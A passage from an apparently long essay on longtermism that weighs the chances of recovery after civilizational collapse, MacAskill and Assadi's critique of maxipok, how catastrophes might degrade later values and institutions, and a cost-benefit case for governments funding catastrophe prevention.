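Many societies have collapsed, but no collapse has been global. Ord notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that when the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome survived, the eastern empire continued, and people in China and the Americas were unaffected. He therefore thinks statistics about how long civilizations last have little relevance. People can trade with their neighbours and learn from them after a regional collapse, but they might have no intact neighbours after a global one.

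The long survival of civilization as a whole is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Ord explains that cities and writing have existed for only about 50 centuries, so their record is compatible with a risk of around 2% per century. Industrial society has lasted about two centuries, so its record doesn't rule out a risk as high as 50% per century.

Some historians think the Black Death helped its survivors. Labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined in western Europe. Rodriguez cites the economic historian Gregory Clark's finding that the gains disappeared within a century. In any case, the plague left farms, tools and buildings intact, so it is weak evidence of how survivors would fare after a nuclear war.

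The estimates that favour recovery are also less independent than they seem. Haydn Belfield says in a comment on the A Happier World video that his own book chapter finds both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely. But Rodriguez's draft draws heavily on her conversations with him, and some of her research went into MacAskill's book, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three had studied the question separately.

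Some more recent work doesn't treat permanent collapse as a separate problem. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review includes irrecoverable collapse in its definition of existential risk but discusses only scenarios related to extinction.

The evidence supports a high chance that some people would survive and farm again, and a fairly high but much less certain chance that their descendants would rebuild industry. It doesn't support a figure as precise as 99.9%. If someone thinks r is 95%, give or take several percentage points, then a 5% chance of mass catastrophe could carry as much long-run risk as a 0.25% chance of extinction, though the equivalent chance of extinction could be several times higher or lower.

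### When one recovery isn't enough

These estimates mostly concern whether survivors could return to something like today's technology. A civilization that did so would again be able to build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens, so it could collapse again. The long-run future depends on whether humanity ever reaches a safe position, perhaps after several collapses.

Models of repeated collapse treat history as a series of stages, with a probability of moving from each stage to another. In a simple version, a civilization with dangerous technology has a chance s of reaching lasting safety and a chance c of collapsing. Otherwise it goes extinct. After a collapse, the survivors rebuild with probability r and face the same chances again. The overall chance of reaching safety, W, is then:

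W = s + c × r × W, so W = s ÷ (1 − c × r)

If s is 60%, c is 30% and r is 90%, then W is about 82%. Immediately after a collapse, the chance of eventually reaching safety is 90% of 82%, or 74%. The collapse has therefore reduced humanity's prospects by a tenth, as the original formula gives when r is 90%. So the possibility of further collapses doesn't automatically make the next one worse, because today's civilization faces that possibility too and V already reflects it.

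Repeated collapse makes a much bigger difference if each new civilization starts with worse chances than the last. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough natural resources to rebuild once or a few times, but is much less sure about many times. Suppose that a rebuilt civilization has only a 40% chance of ever reaching safety, because easily mined coal and metals have become scarce. The calculation changes as follows:

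chance of safety before any collapse: 60% + 30% × 90% × 40% = 70.8%

chance of safety just after a collapse: 90% × 40% = 36%

The collapse now reduces humanity's prospects by about half, even though the survivors still have a 90% chance of rebuilding. For the long-run future, it is about half as bad as extinction.

A second civilization could also have better chances than the first. It would inherit books and refined metal, and its people might be more careful with dangerous technology if they knew what had happened before. But it would have to live through the whole dangerous period again, including the decades that today's civilization has already survived.

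If scarce resources are the main obstacle to recovery, it may be more important to leave coal in the ground than to help survivors recover quickly. Wars that destroy cities would also be worse than pandemics that kill as many people but leave buildings and machines for later generations.

Nobody knows the right numbers for such models. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* (MichaelA, 2020) proposed estimating them and pointed out that "recovery" might mean the return of economic output, of political institutions or of values, each with different odds. Michael Wiebe replied that a simple model would help frame the question, but that the results of a more detailed one would depend almost entirely on its assumptions. Another commenter, Arepo, later built two calculators for exploring the question without trying to settle it.

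Even a simple model has to include both r, the chance that survivors rebuild, and q, the share of humanity's earlier prospects that a rebuilt civilization would have. The formula then uses r × q in place of r. In the opening example, r was 98%, and a 5% chance of mass catastrophe carried a long-run risk of 0.1%. If r stays at 98% but q is 90%, the risk is 5% × (1 − 0.98 × 0.9), or about 0.6%. Most of that risk comes from futures in which the survivors do rebuild, but with reduced prospects.

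## Whether all futures without existential catastrophe are about equally good

A civilization that rebuilds after a nuclear war but keeps only 90% of its earlier prospects has avoided existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, this is an OK outcome, just as it would be if the civilization had lost nothing. Ignoring the lost 10% is reasonable only if such in-between outcomes are rare.

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they define it as the claim that possible futures cluster either near zero value or near some very high value, with little probability in between, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters. They measure value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Bostrom partly acknowledged the assumption when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful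 if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, rather than varying continuously.

If Dichotomy is true and the futures within each cluster are nearly equal in value, the only way to make a large difference is to shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one. MacAskill and Assadi accept this reasoning but think Dichotomy is probably false.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

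To show what maxipok leaves out, they divide the effect of any action x into two parts:

ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

ΔEVx is the expected value that doing x adds compared with a baseline b, in which someone wastes the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do x and no existential catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. Futures after an existential catastrophe count as having zero value.

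The first product, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. Under Maxipok, only existential impact counts.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without a world government is worth 1 when humanity survives, and there are no other existential risks, the calculation is:

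existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

overall impact: 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government prevents every extinction it could, but it still lowers the future's value by a net 4%. Someone following maxipok would still support it, because a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on invented figures. If the extinction risk were above 5%, the world government would be the better choice. A real government could roughly estimate the extinction risk, but it could hardly estimate a 5% drop in the value of all later civilization. A believer in Dichotomy would also deny that a permanent 5% loss is likely. On that view, the world government would either relax its control, letting civilization reach its full potential, or cause the loss of nearly all that potential.

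### Convergence on good values

One reason to believe this is that any reasonably good civilization might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or gets pulled in. A civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who rules the whole world. He might learn what is good and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he could arrange never to hear them. His world could be anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what he happened to want.

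An argument from economics is harder to dismiss: people tend to run out of selfish wants, but they can keep spending money on doing good. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + 0.01 × y, where x is the dollars she spends on herself and y is the dollars she spends on doing good. Once she has spent $10,000 on herself, she gets more satisfaction from spending the next dollar on doing good. With $20,000 she would give away half, and with $1 billion she would give away 99.999%. If future people are extremely rich, even a weak preference for doing good could lead them to spend most of the world's resources on it.

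But some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Generous people can also be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that they might spend their fortunes building endless temples to their god.

Better information might correct some of these mistakes. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter OscarD argued that ignorance and poor reasoning cause some of today's moral disagreements. Future people who knew that their peers were just as rational might also trust everyone's combined judgement over their own intuitions. But he agreed that we shouldn't count on it. Toby Tremlett, who organised the discussion, wondered whether the ideologies most likely to take over are those that forbid all others, in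 which case the world might converge on something extreme.

### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy could also be true if value has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would come close to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of 100 billion wonderfully happy people, with no war, hardly any suffering and a restored natural world. They find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify swapping this society for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. In the symposium, MacAskill said it even seemed problematic to accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a similar utopia 20 times as large.

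The ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to come close to it, but not so low that today's world is already close, because then the long-run future would offer little more to gain.

A ceiling also makes the value of helping people today depend on how much happiness exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. They add that if the universe already contains many happy beings, humanity could change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens towards a ceiling is almost a straight line, so people who believe in the ceiling should act much like people who don't.

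Their most serious objection is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit, even if goodness does. A utopia ten times as large may not be ten times as good, but a hell ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within humanity's reach. If a utopia confined to our solar system is already near the upper limit of goodness, a hell that filled all those systems could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. If the chance of such a hell were greater than about one in 10^22, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation, and people should promote extinction instead of preventing it.

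This conclusion relies on the same kind of tiny probability that makes Bostrom's largest figures hard to trust, so someone who ignores such probabilities can reject it. But without a floor, terrible futures would still differ enormously and wouldn't form a single cluster.

### The best uses of resources

Another way to defend Dichotomy is to claim that the best uses of matter and energy are vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that produces the most intense pleasure possible for each joule of energy. On this view, almost any other civilization would be worth less than a thousandth as much as one that filled space with valorium.

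The evidence for this is thin and mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. In straw polls, people generally refused a 50% risk of death for a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though a wish not to die could explain that. None of this is much evidence about what very different minds could feel, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

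Even if the claim is true, it gives little support to the usual priority on preventing extinction. A peaceful, happy world of ordinary humans would be worth almost nothing compared with the best possible future, so it would belong in the same cluster as extinction. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker who took part in the symposium, holds a similar view. He expects a spacefaring civilization to achieve about 0.0001% of the possible value by default. On that estimate, raising the chance of making the best use of 1% of the universe by one percentage point would add 0.01% of the possible value, 100 times as much as preventing extinction. He admitted that his numbers were not well grounded and that in practice he spends more on reducing extinction risk, partly because he does not want to die in his thirties.

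### Divided resources and uncertainty

Different groups may also share the future. Suppose one group controls 30% of the star systems within reach and uses them as well as possible, while the other groups produce almost nothing of value. The future is about 30% as good as it could be. If the first group's share rises to 31%, the future improves by one percentage point, though no one has prevented a catastrophe. Individuals could divide their own resources in the same way. MacAskill and Assadi think this possibility undermines Dichotomy even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest.

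The argument is strongest if there are only a few groups. One reader of the paper pointed out that with a vast number of groups, good and bad territories might average out, making the total nearly the same in every future where humanity survives. Avoiding extinction before space settlement might then matter most after all.

Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a theory on which a future between the clusters has a 2% probability, and 40% confident in one on which it has an 80% probability. Her overall probability of such a future is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 80%, or about 33%. Although she thinks Dichotomy is probably true, she should take in-between futures seriously.

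MacAskill and Assadi concede that this is too quick, because much more could be at stake if Dichotomy is true. If the best futures are a thousand times more valuable on the first theory, that theory could determine her decisions even if she has little confidence in it. On a more extreme theory, they might be 100,000 times more valuable, and on another, ten billion times. Unless her confidence falls as fast as the claimed value rises, the most extreme theory always determines her decisions, and the expected value has no finite limit.

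### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, so one case in which it gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it. A reader made this point in reply to MacAskill and Assadi, and said maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. Their paper attacks a much stricter principle, which is that in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe.

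The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent changes that would predictably take us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of those futures' value. These changes would themselves be existential catastrophes, so anyone following maxipok would already try to prevent them, and cases like the world government would be exceptions.

This is a good defence of maxipok as a habit of thought, but it needs evidence that the exceptions are rare. Maxipok's critics also need to offer a better rule before people give up a useful one. MacAskill and Assadi propose postponing irreversible decisions, requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, and spreading power among the institutions likely to govern advanced AI. They don't estimate how much any of these measures would improve the future.

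MacAskill had already argued that improving the future might matter more than ensuring survival. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, of the best possible future's value in expectation. Guaranteeing survival without making the future any better would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. By this measure, the problem of mediocre futures is 36 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

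The ratio is less extreme for small improvements. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising the value of surviving futures by one percentage point adds 0.008. If the second improvement is more than eight times as hard to achieve, preventing catastrophe is still the better use of effort. MacAskill accepts that if his argument fails, it will be because work on better futures is too hard. Ben West commented below the post that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most robust ways to create a flourishing future.

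### The 2025 debate

The Effective Altruism Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* on this question in March 2025. Participants said how far they agreed that the next available person or donor would do better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures where "we" survive.

The organisers defined "we" as all intelligent life from Earth, which confused people. By that definition, "we" would survive even if an AI killed every human and then built its own civilization. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore classed most work against AI disasters as improving futures where "we" survive. Another participant ignored the definition because it changed the question so much. The votes are a poor guide to participants' views on human extinction, but the reasons they gave are informative.

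Mikhail Samin took a position close to Dichotomy. He argued that if humanity gets advanced AI right, it will achieve most of the possible value almost automatically, so small changes near the maximum matter little. Others in the thread favoured work to prevent extinction without assuming anything like this. A participant called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. In the symposium, Mogensen worried that changes to values and institutions may fade, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that some arrangements could become permanent this century, and that this was more likely than extinction.

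Some participants also doubted that anyone should try to choose humanity's future in such detail. Tremlett noted that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Ozzie Gooen feared a zero-sum contest, because capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5% less for everyone else.

MacAskill shares some of this worry and wants society to keep many futures open until people have reflected on them. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends preparing for a good process of reflection without yet committing to a particular version of it. In practice, this aim overlaps heavily with preventing existential catastrophe, because extinction or a permanent tyranny would end the reflection.

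### Wars and pandemics that leave survivors

The argument against Dichotomy is only indirectly relevant to mass catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi write mainly about AI systems that could enforce a constitution indefinitely and about who will control resources in space. They don't examine how a war or pandemic that killed billions of people would affect the values of the survivors' descendants.

Their formula still applies to such an event. Suppose a nuclear war has a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential, which is Ord's estimate, and that if humanity recovers, later civilization is permanently 5% worse. If the future without the war is worth 1 and there are no other risks, the war's effects are:

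existential impact: (0.98 − 1) × 1 = −0.02

trajectory impact: 0.98 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.049

About 70% of the long-run loss comes from futures in which humanity recovers. Someone using maxipok would ignore that part.

Even a much smaller lasting effect could reverse a decision. In the earlier example of maxipok, a policy cut existential risk from 0.10% to 0.09% but caused a war that killed a billion people. If the war also made the later future worse by just over one part in 10,000, the policy would do more long-run harm than good.

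Rejecting Dichotomy therefore gives longtermists another possible reason to prevent mass catastrophes. It doesn't give the deaths themselves any more weight, so critics such as Torres and Crary would still have the same complaint.

*Against Maxipok*, a summary from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, recommends attending to any event if decisions around it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The imagined nuclear war easily passes that threshold, even on Ord's 2% alone, but the extra 5% loss is only an assumption. OscarD guessed in the symposium that a catastrophic pandemic would be roughly neutral for later values, since it might either destroy liberal democracies or frighten survivors into cooperating. If he is right, the expected trajectory impact is close to zero, and the long-run case for preventing such a pandemic depends again on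 the chance that humanity wouldn't recover.

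## How a mass catastrophe could change later values and institutions

In the last example, we assumed that a nuclear war would leave later civilization permanently 5% worse. For such a loss to be realistic, a disaster would have to damage values or institutions in ways that last even after cities and industry are rebuilt.

Let t be the share of the future's value that humanity loses even though it recovers. (It equals 1 − q in the models of repeated collapse.) The loss formula then becomes:

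loss = D + V × [e + (1 − e) × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × r × t]

Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a catastrophe from which survivors are certain to recover, and t is 1%. The expected loss is 5% × 1%, or 0.05% of the future, which is half the expected loss from a 0.1% risk of extinction. If the chance of recovery is 98%, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from failure to recover is 0.1%, and t adds about 0.05%.

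Because t is an average over everything that might follow the recovery, it can be positive even if lasting damage is unlikely. It can also be negative if the survivors' descendants would probably do better than we would have.

### How an emergency could become permanent

In the GiveWell post, Beckstead points out that much of humanity's social progress happened in the last few centuries, including the spread of democracy, the abolition of slavery and the rise of women's equality. He guesses that scholars agree even less about whether this progress was inevitable than about whether industrialization was, so his worry about technological progress applies to social progress too.

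A catastrophe that hit open societies especially hard would leave authoritarian governments with a larger share of the world's people, factories and soldiers. Beckstead worries about an authoritarian state becoming as influential as the United States is today. As culture becomes more global, it may get easier for one set of values to dominate everywhere.

Countries that escaped the worst could also become less free. A government facing famine might ration food, close its borders and ban strikes, and citizens who accepted these measures in the emergency might be unable to reverse them later. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects people's values after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a rebuilding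 society might control infighting through authoritarian rule, or through a fierce group loyalty that doesn't extend to outsiders.

States that distrust each other are more likely to fight and to arm themselves. Beckstead notes that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and that a similar programme with later technology could be far more destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay traces the Manhattan Project to the Second World War, India's nuclear weapons programme to its rivalry with China, and Pakistan's to its rivalry with India. War leads governments to fund new technology, makes them willing to take risks to get it first, and leaves them too hostile to each other to agree on limits.

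In those conditions, less careful people might make irreversible mistakes. Beckstead thinks an AI with goals that conflict with human values is much more likely to come from mediocre scientists working for a dictatorship in a violent world than from excellent ones in an open society. He has similar worries about genetic enhancement and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

Jim Terry, in a comment on Beckstead's post, described a quicker way for one catastrophe to lead to another. A devastating biological attack could drive another country to develop even worse weapons, or a climate catastrophe could lead someone to try untested geoengineering. The loss belongs in e if extinction follows at once, and in t if a rebuilt civilization later destroys itself because its institutions are worse than ours.

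None of these steps has to be probable for t to reach 1%. Suppose the catastrophe adds 10 percentage points to the chance that authoritarian states dominate the rebuilt world, that they then have a 20% chance of making their rule permanent, and that permanent rule destroys half of the future's value. Then t is 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. Only the added 10 points count, since authoritarian states might dominate the world even without a catastrophe.

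### Which countries would be left

OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks Beckstead and MacAskill are wrong about who would suffer most. The United States and Europe would be major targets in a nuclear war, but China and Russia would be hit about as badly. Relying partly on answers from language models, OscarD lists Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa as the regions a nuclear winter would probably affect least. Regions would fare better if they are far from the targets, have a coast for fishing and warmth, and grow more food than they need. The least affected regions are also unusually democratic.

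This is a good reason to expect some democracies to survive, but Beckstead's claim is about their power relative to their rivals. Australia and New Zealand have only about 32 million people. If several hundred million people survived elsewhere under authoritarian governments, the remaining democracies might have little influence. Other disasters, such as a pandemic that spread mainly in big cities, would also affect different places.

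New democracies might arise even if the existing ones collapsed. OscarD used the AI model Claude to list 74 major civilizations and score how democratic each one was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it. Democracy seems to have begun independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, in Tlaxcala (in present-day Mexico) and among the Iroquois. OscarD calls this weak evidence and checked only the borderline cases by hand. If we crudely treat 4 in 74 as a 5% chance that any one society develops democracy independently, then 40 isolated societies would have an 87% chance of producing at least one democracy (1 − 0.95^40).

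The long-run future depends more on which society industrializes first and spreads. OscarD expects this to be a democracy, because the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* that inclusive political institutions support long-run growth. But according to the summary of the book in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, institutions that exploit most of the population can also deliver growth while an economy is far from the technological frontier. Survivors rebuilding from old books and machines would be far from that frontier for most of their recovery, so a dictatorship might keep pace with its rivals until near the end.

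### Better or worse values the second time

*Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (Aldred, 2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which civilization collapses, 90% of people die and technology later recovers completely. It then asked them to guess how many of these worlds would end up with worse, similar or better values than ours. The last column of the table assumes that worse values would reduce the future's value by 10% and better values would increase it by 10%.

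| Respondent | Worse | Similar | Better | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharmake | 69 | 30 | 1 | 6.8% |
| Aldred | 50 | 20 | 30 | 2% |
| Charles Guthmann | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0% |
| Jack_S | 45 | – | 55 | −1% |

These are guesses by four people on a forum, and Guthmann said he had almost no idea. They disagree even about whether t is positive. A 5% chance of catastrophe would reduce the value of the future by 0.34% on Sharmake's numbers and increase it by 0.05% on Jack_S's.

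Jack_S, who had discussed the question in a reading group, described two ways of thinking about it. If today's values are about average for a civilization at our stage, survivors who remembered some of our moral progress would start well ahead of people in 1000 BC, and might end up ahead of us. But perhaps we have been unusually lucky, for instance because no fascist or communist dictatorship ever ruled the whole world. If a collapse also wiped out education and literacy, the survivors would have to start again without that luck. MacAskill leans towards the second view, at least about democracy, which he thinks is more widespread today than we should expect if history ran again.

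We can't easily tell how lucky we have been, because we judge other values by our own. OscarD remarked that the Romans were probably proud of their moral progress too. David Manheim, replying to Jack_S, saw no reason to think our history had gone better than most. He suggested that if other empires had dominated the modern world, they might have developed a more egalitarian view of economics. He also expected most modern values to survive any catastrophe that killed fewer than 99% of people, although the collapse of social norms might do permanent damage.

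### Plague and war in the historical record

The Black Death is the best-known catastrophe that seems to have improved institutions. It made labour scarce and weakened serfdom in western Europe. Younger sons and women gained the most, according to an account Colin Rust quotes in the comments on the GiveWell post. After a nuclear winter, however, harvests would fall along with the population, so food might be scarcer than labour, and whoever controlled the grain stores would have the power. Scarce labour also doesn't always bring freedom, since serfdom became harsher in much of eastern Europe in the centuries after the plague.

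The world wars had both good and bad political effects. After the First World War, governments founded the League of Nations, which failed to prevent a second. Rust notes that by some measures world trade didn't regain its pre-war level until the 1990s. After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations, and the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the decades since then a "Long Peace" between the great powers. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay considers whether terrible wars might make later ones less likely, but concludes that wars usually cause more wars. The Second World War also led to the invention of nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much of the peace came from new institutions and how much from fear of those weapons.

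A war's effect on later values and institutions also depends on who wins. Beckstead notes that the Second World War could have ended less favourably, with serious consequences for social progress. If Germany had won, people might now cite the war as proof that catastrophes destroy democracy.

A stronger test than these episodes would follow many places over several generations. Researchers could compare districts that lost a third of their people to famine, epidemic or war with similar districts that lost few, and check whether voting patterns or trust in strangers still differed a century later. Such a study could show that local effects last. But t depends mainly on which values and political systems come to dominate the whole world, and researchers have no second world to compare with ours.

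### Warnings and extra time

In the comments on the GiveWell post, Soeren Mindermann questioned Beckstead's view that people learn only narrow lessons from disasters, suggesting that it depends on the cause. The 1918 influenza wasn't caused by a failure of international coordination, but a future catastrophe may well be, and governments might learn from it to cooperate more generally. Beckstead replied that coordination failures had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, yet those wars did little to prepare countries to cooperate on climate change.

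Some experimental evidence suggests that shared problems can unite enemies. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, which the Center on Long-Term Risk essay cites, two hostile groups at a summer camp came together when they faced a problem that neither could solve alone. A pandemic might have this effect on rival countries, but a nuclear war probably wouldn't, since each side would blame the other.

Mindermann also defended the idea that a setback could give institutions more time to mature. He thought that, in the best case, a catastrophe might delay dangerous technologies by a few hundred years, during which society might improve as much as it has over the past few centuries. Beckstead accepted that institutions would have longer to improve, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. He thought civilization was already on course to be reasonably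 well prepared, so a major change was more likely to raise the risk than lower it.

Extra time helps only if institutions recover faster than dangerous technology does. They may not, because survivors could copy a machine from a manual, but a court works only if powerful people obey it.

### Whether the effects would fade

Even if a catastrophe made values worse for several centuries, the effects might disappear long before most future people were born. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the general form of this objection "persistence skepticism". On this view, the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in moral values all fade eventually, and only the extinction of civilization has lasting effects. If that is right, t is close to zero.

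In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel is spinning, but it always settles in one slot. Until now, dictators have died, their successors have had different ideas, and foreign rivals or new inventions have upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove these limits. A regime could train an AI to enforce its constitution, keep copies in many places, and check later versions against the original. Its rulers might also live indefinitely or design citizens who would never want to rebel. MacAskill and Assadi use the term "lock-in" for civilization entering a state it is extremely unlikely to leave.

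A catastrophe could have permanent effects even if the changes it caused were temporary at first. A government that had secured its power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, until it had the technology to stay in power for good. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Denkenberger, a commenter on OscarD's post, reasoned similarly that if values were worse for only a short time, but people built advanced AI during that time, the AI might make those values permanent.

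The size of t therefore depends heavily on timing. Suppose a catastrophe damages values so badly that locking them in immediately would cost 10% of the future's value. Suppose also that half of the damage fades every 50 years, and that there is a 50% chance of lock-in when advanced AI arrives. Then:

t = 50% × 10% × 0.5^(years until advanced AI ÷ 50)

If advanced AI arrives 25 years after the catastrophe, t is about 3.5%, compared with only 0.08% if it arrives after 300 years. A pandemic that killed 500 million people but barely delayed AI could therefore do more lasting damage to values than a nuclear war that killed billions and set industry back by centuries. The war would still carry a greater risk that the survivors never recovered.

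MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement. The history of earlier regimes can't confirm it because none of them had the technology he describes.

He also argues that the effects of extinction could partly fade. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taken together, these estimates imply only about a one-in-four chance that it would stay empty. If the replacement civilizations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing replaced us. The 0.05% loss in the opening example would then be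 twice as large as the loss from a 0.1% risk of extinction, instead of half as large.

### Whether this answers the moral charge

A positive t makes it more important to prevent mass catastrophes, but only because of their effects on later ages.

Consider two hypothetical disasters that each kill a billion people. One destroys several leading democracies and has a t of 1%. The other strikes countries with little influence on world politics and has a t of 0.1%. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10^16 future lives, the loss is 10^14 lives for the first disaster and 10^13 for the second. The billion deaths hardly affect either total. By this reckoning, preventing the first disaster is about ten times as important, only because its victims lived in countries that have more influence on the future.

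A negative t creates a worse problem, which Jack_S's reading group noticed: longtermists who felt confident that values would improve after a collapse might have to regard the collapse as acceptable, or even desirable. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the benefit from a t of −1% would outweigh a billion deaths 100,000 times over. With only 32 billion expected future lives, as in the earlier example of persistently high risk, the same t would be worth 320 million lives, which is less than the billion lost. To still oppose the collapse, someone who accepts the larger estimate would need a moral rule against allowing mass death, whatever its consequences.

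The Center on Long-Term Risk essay considers whether catastrophes might improve the far future, but advises against ever supporting them because so many other people care deeply about preventing short-term harm. That conclusion is right, but it rests on respect for other people's concerns rather than on the harm to the victims. The essay also mostly declines to support shelters and other help with recovery, partly because survivors might go on to spread suffering through space. Few longtermists give preventing suffering that much priority over everything else. Yet an argument based only on long-run consequences can favour preventing a catastrophe while opposing help for its survivors.

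MacAskill, by contrast, says that mass catastrophes matter because of the enormous harm they would do to the present generation, and adds their long-run effects as a further concern. That answers the charge of indifference, but if he also accepted Bostrom's numbers, the long-run effects would still determine nearly every choice between policies.

Crary would probably not be satisfied either, since she argues that longtermism is a poor guide to caring about future people even without its emphasis on existential dangers. She also accuses longtermists of failing to examine institutions. Beckstead's mechanisms do concern institutions, but he treats the present ones mainly as an achievement to protect.

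Crutchfield (2022), in *Societal Collapse and Intergenerational Disparities in Suffering*, argues that a collapse would leave the "transitional generation" far worse off than anyone born later. These people grow up before the collapse, live through it and spend the rest of their lives in what remains. Their suffering is part of D in the loss formula and would be just as bad if t were zero.

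## The case for prevention that counts only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue that the harm to people alive now is reason enough for governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes. They focus on the United States and on the dangers of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules.

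### The value of a statistical life

To compare lives with money, agencies start from what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This isn't the price of any particular person's life, since hardly anyone would agree to die for $7 million.

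Economists estimate these amounts by asking people or by observing which products they buy and which jobs they take. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million and a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. It would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety, among other things. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe (at least 5 billion deaths) during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

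1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5/9.
2. Cutting the risk of the event by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years gives $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

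The programme is worth about 1.6 times its cost. About 79% of the American life-years it would save belong to people already alive, so it is worth $510 billion to them alone.

Several of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest official value for a life and the highest official discount rate, and they assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. They consider a cut of 0.5 points more reasonable. With that figure, the main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, they find the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

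### Why they leave out future generations

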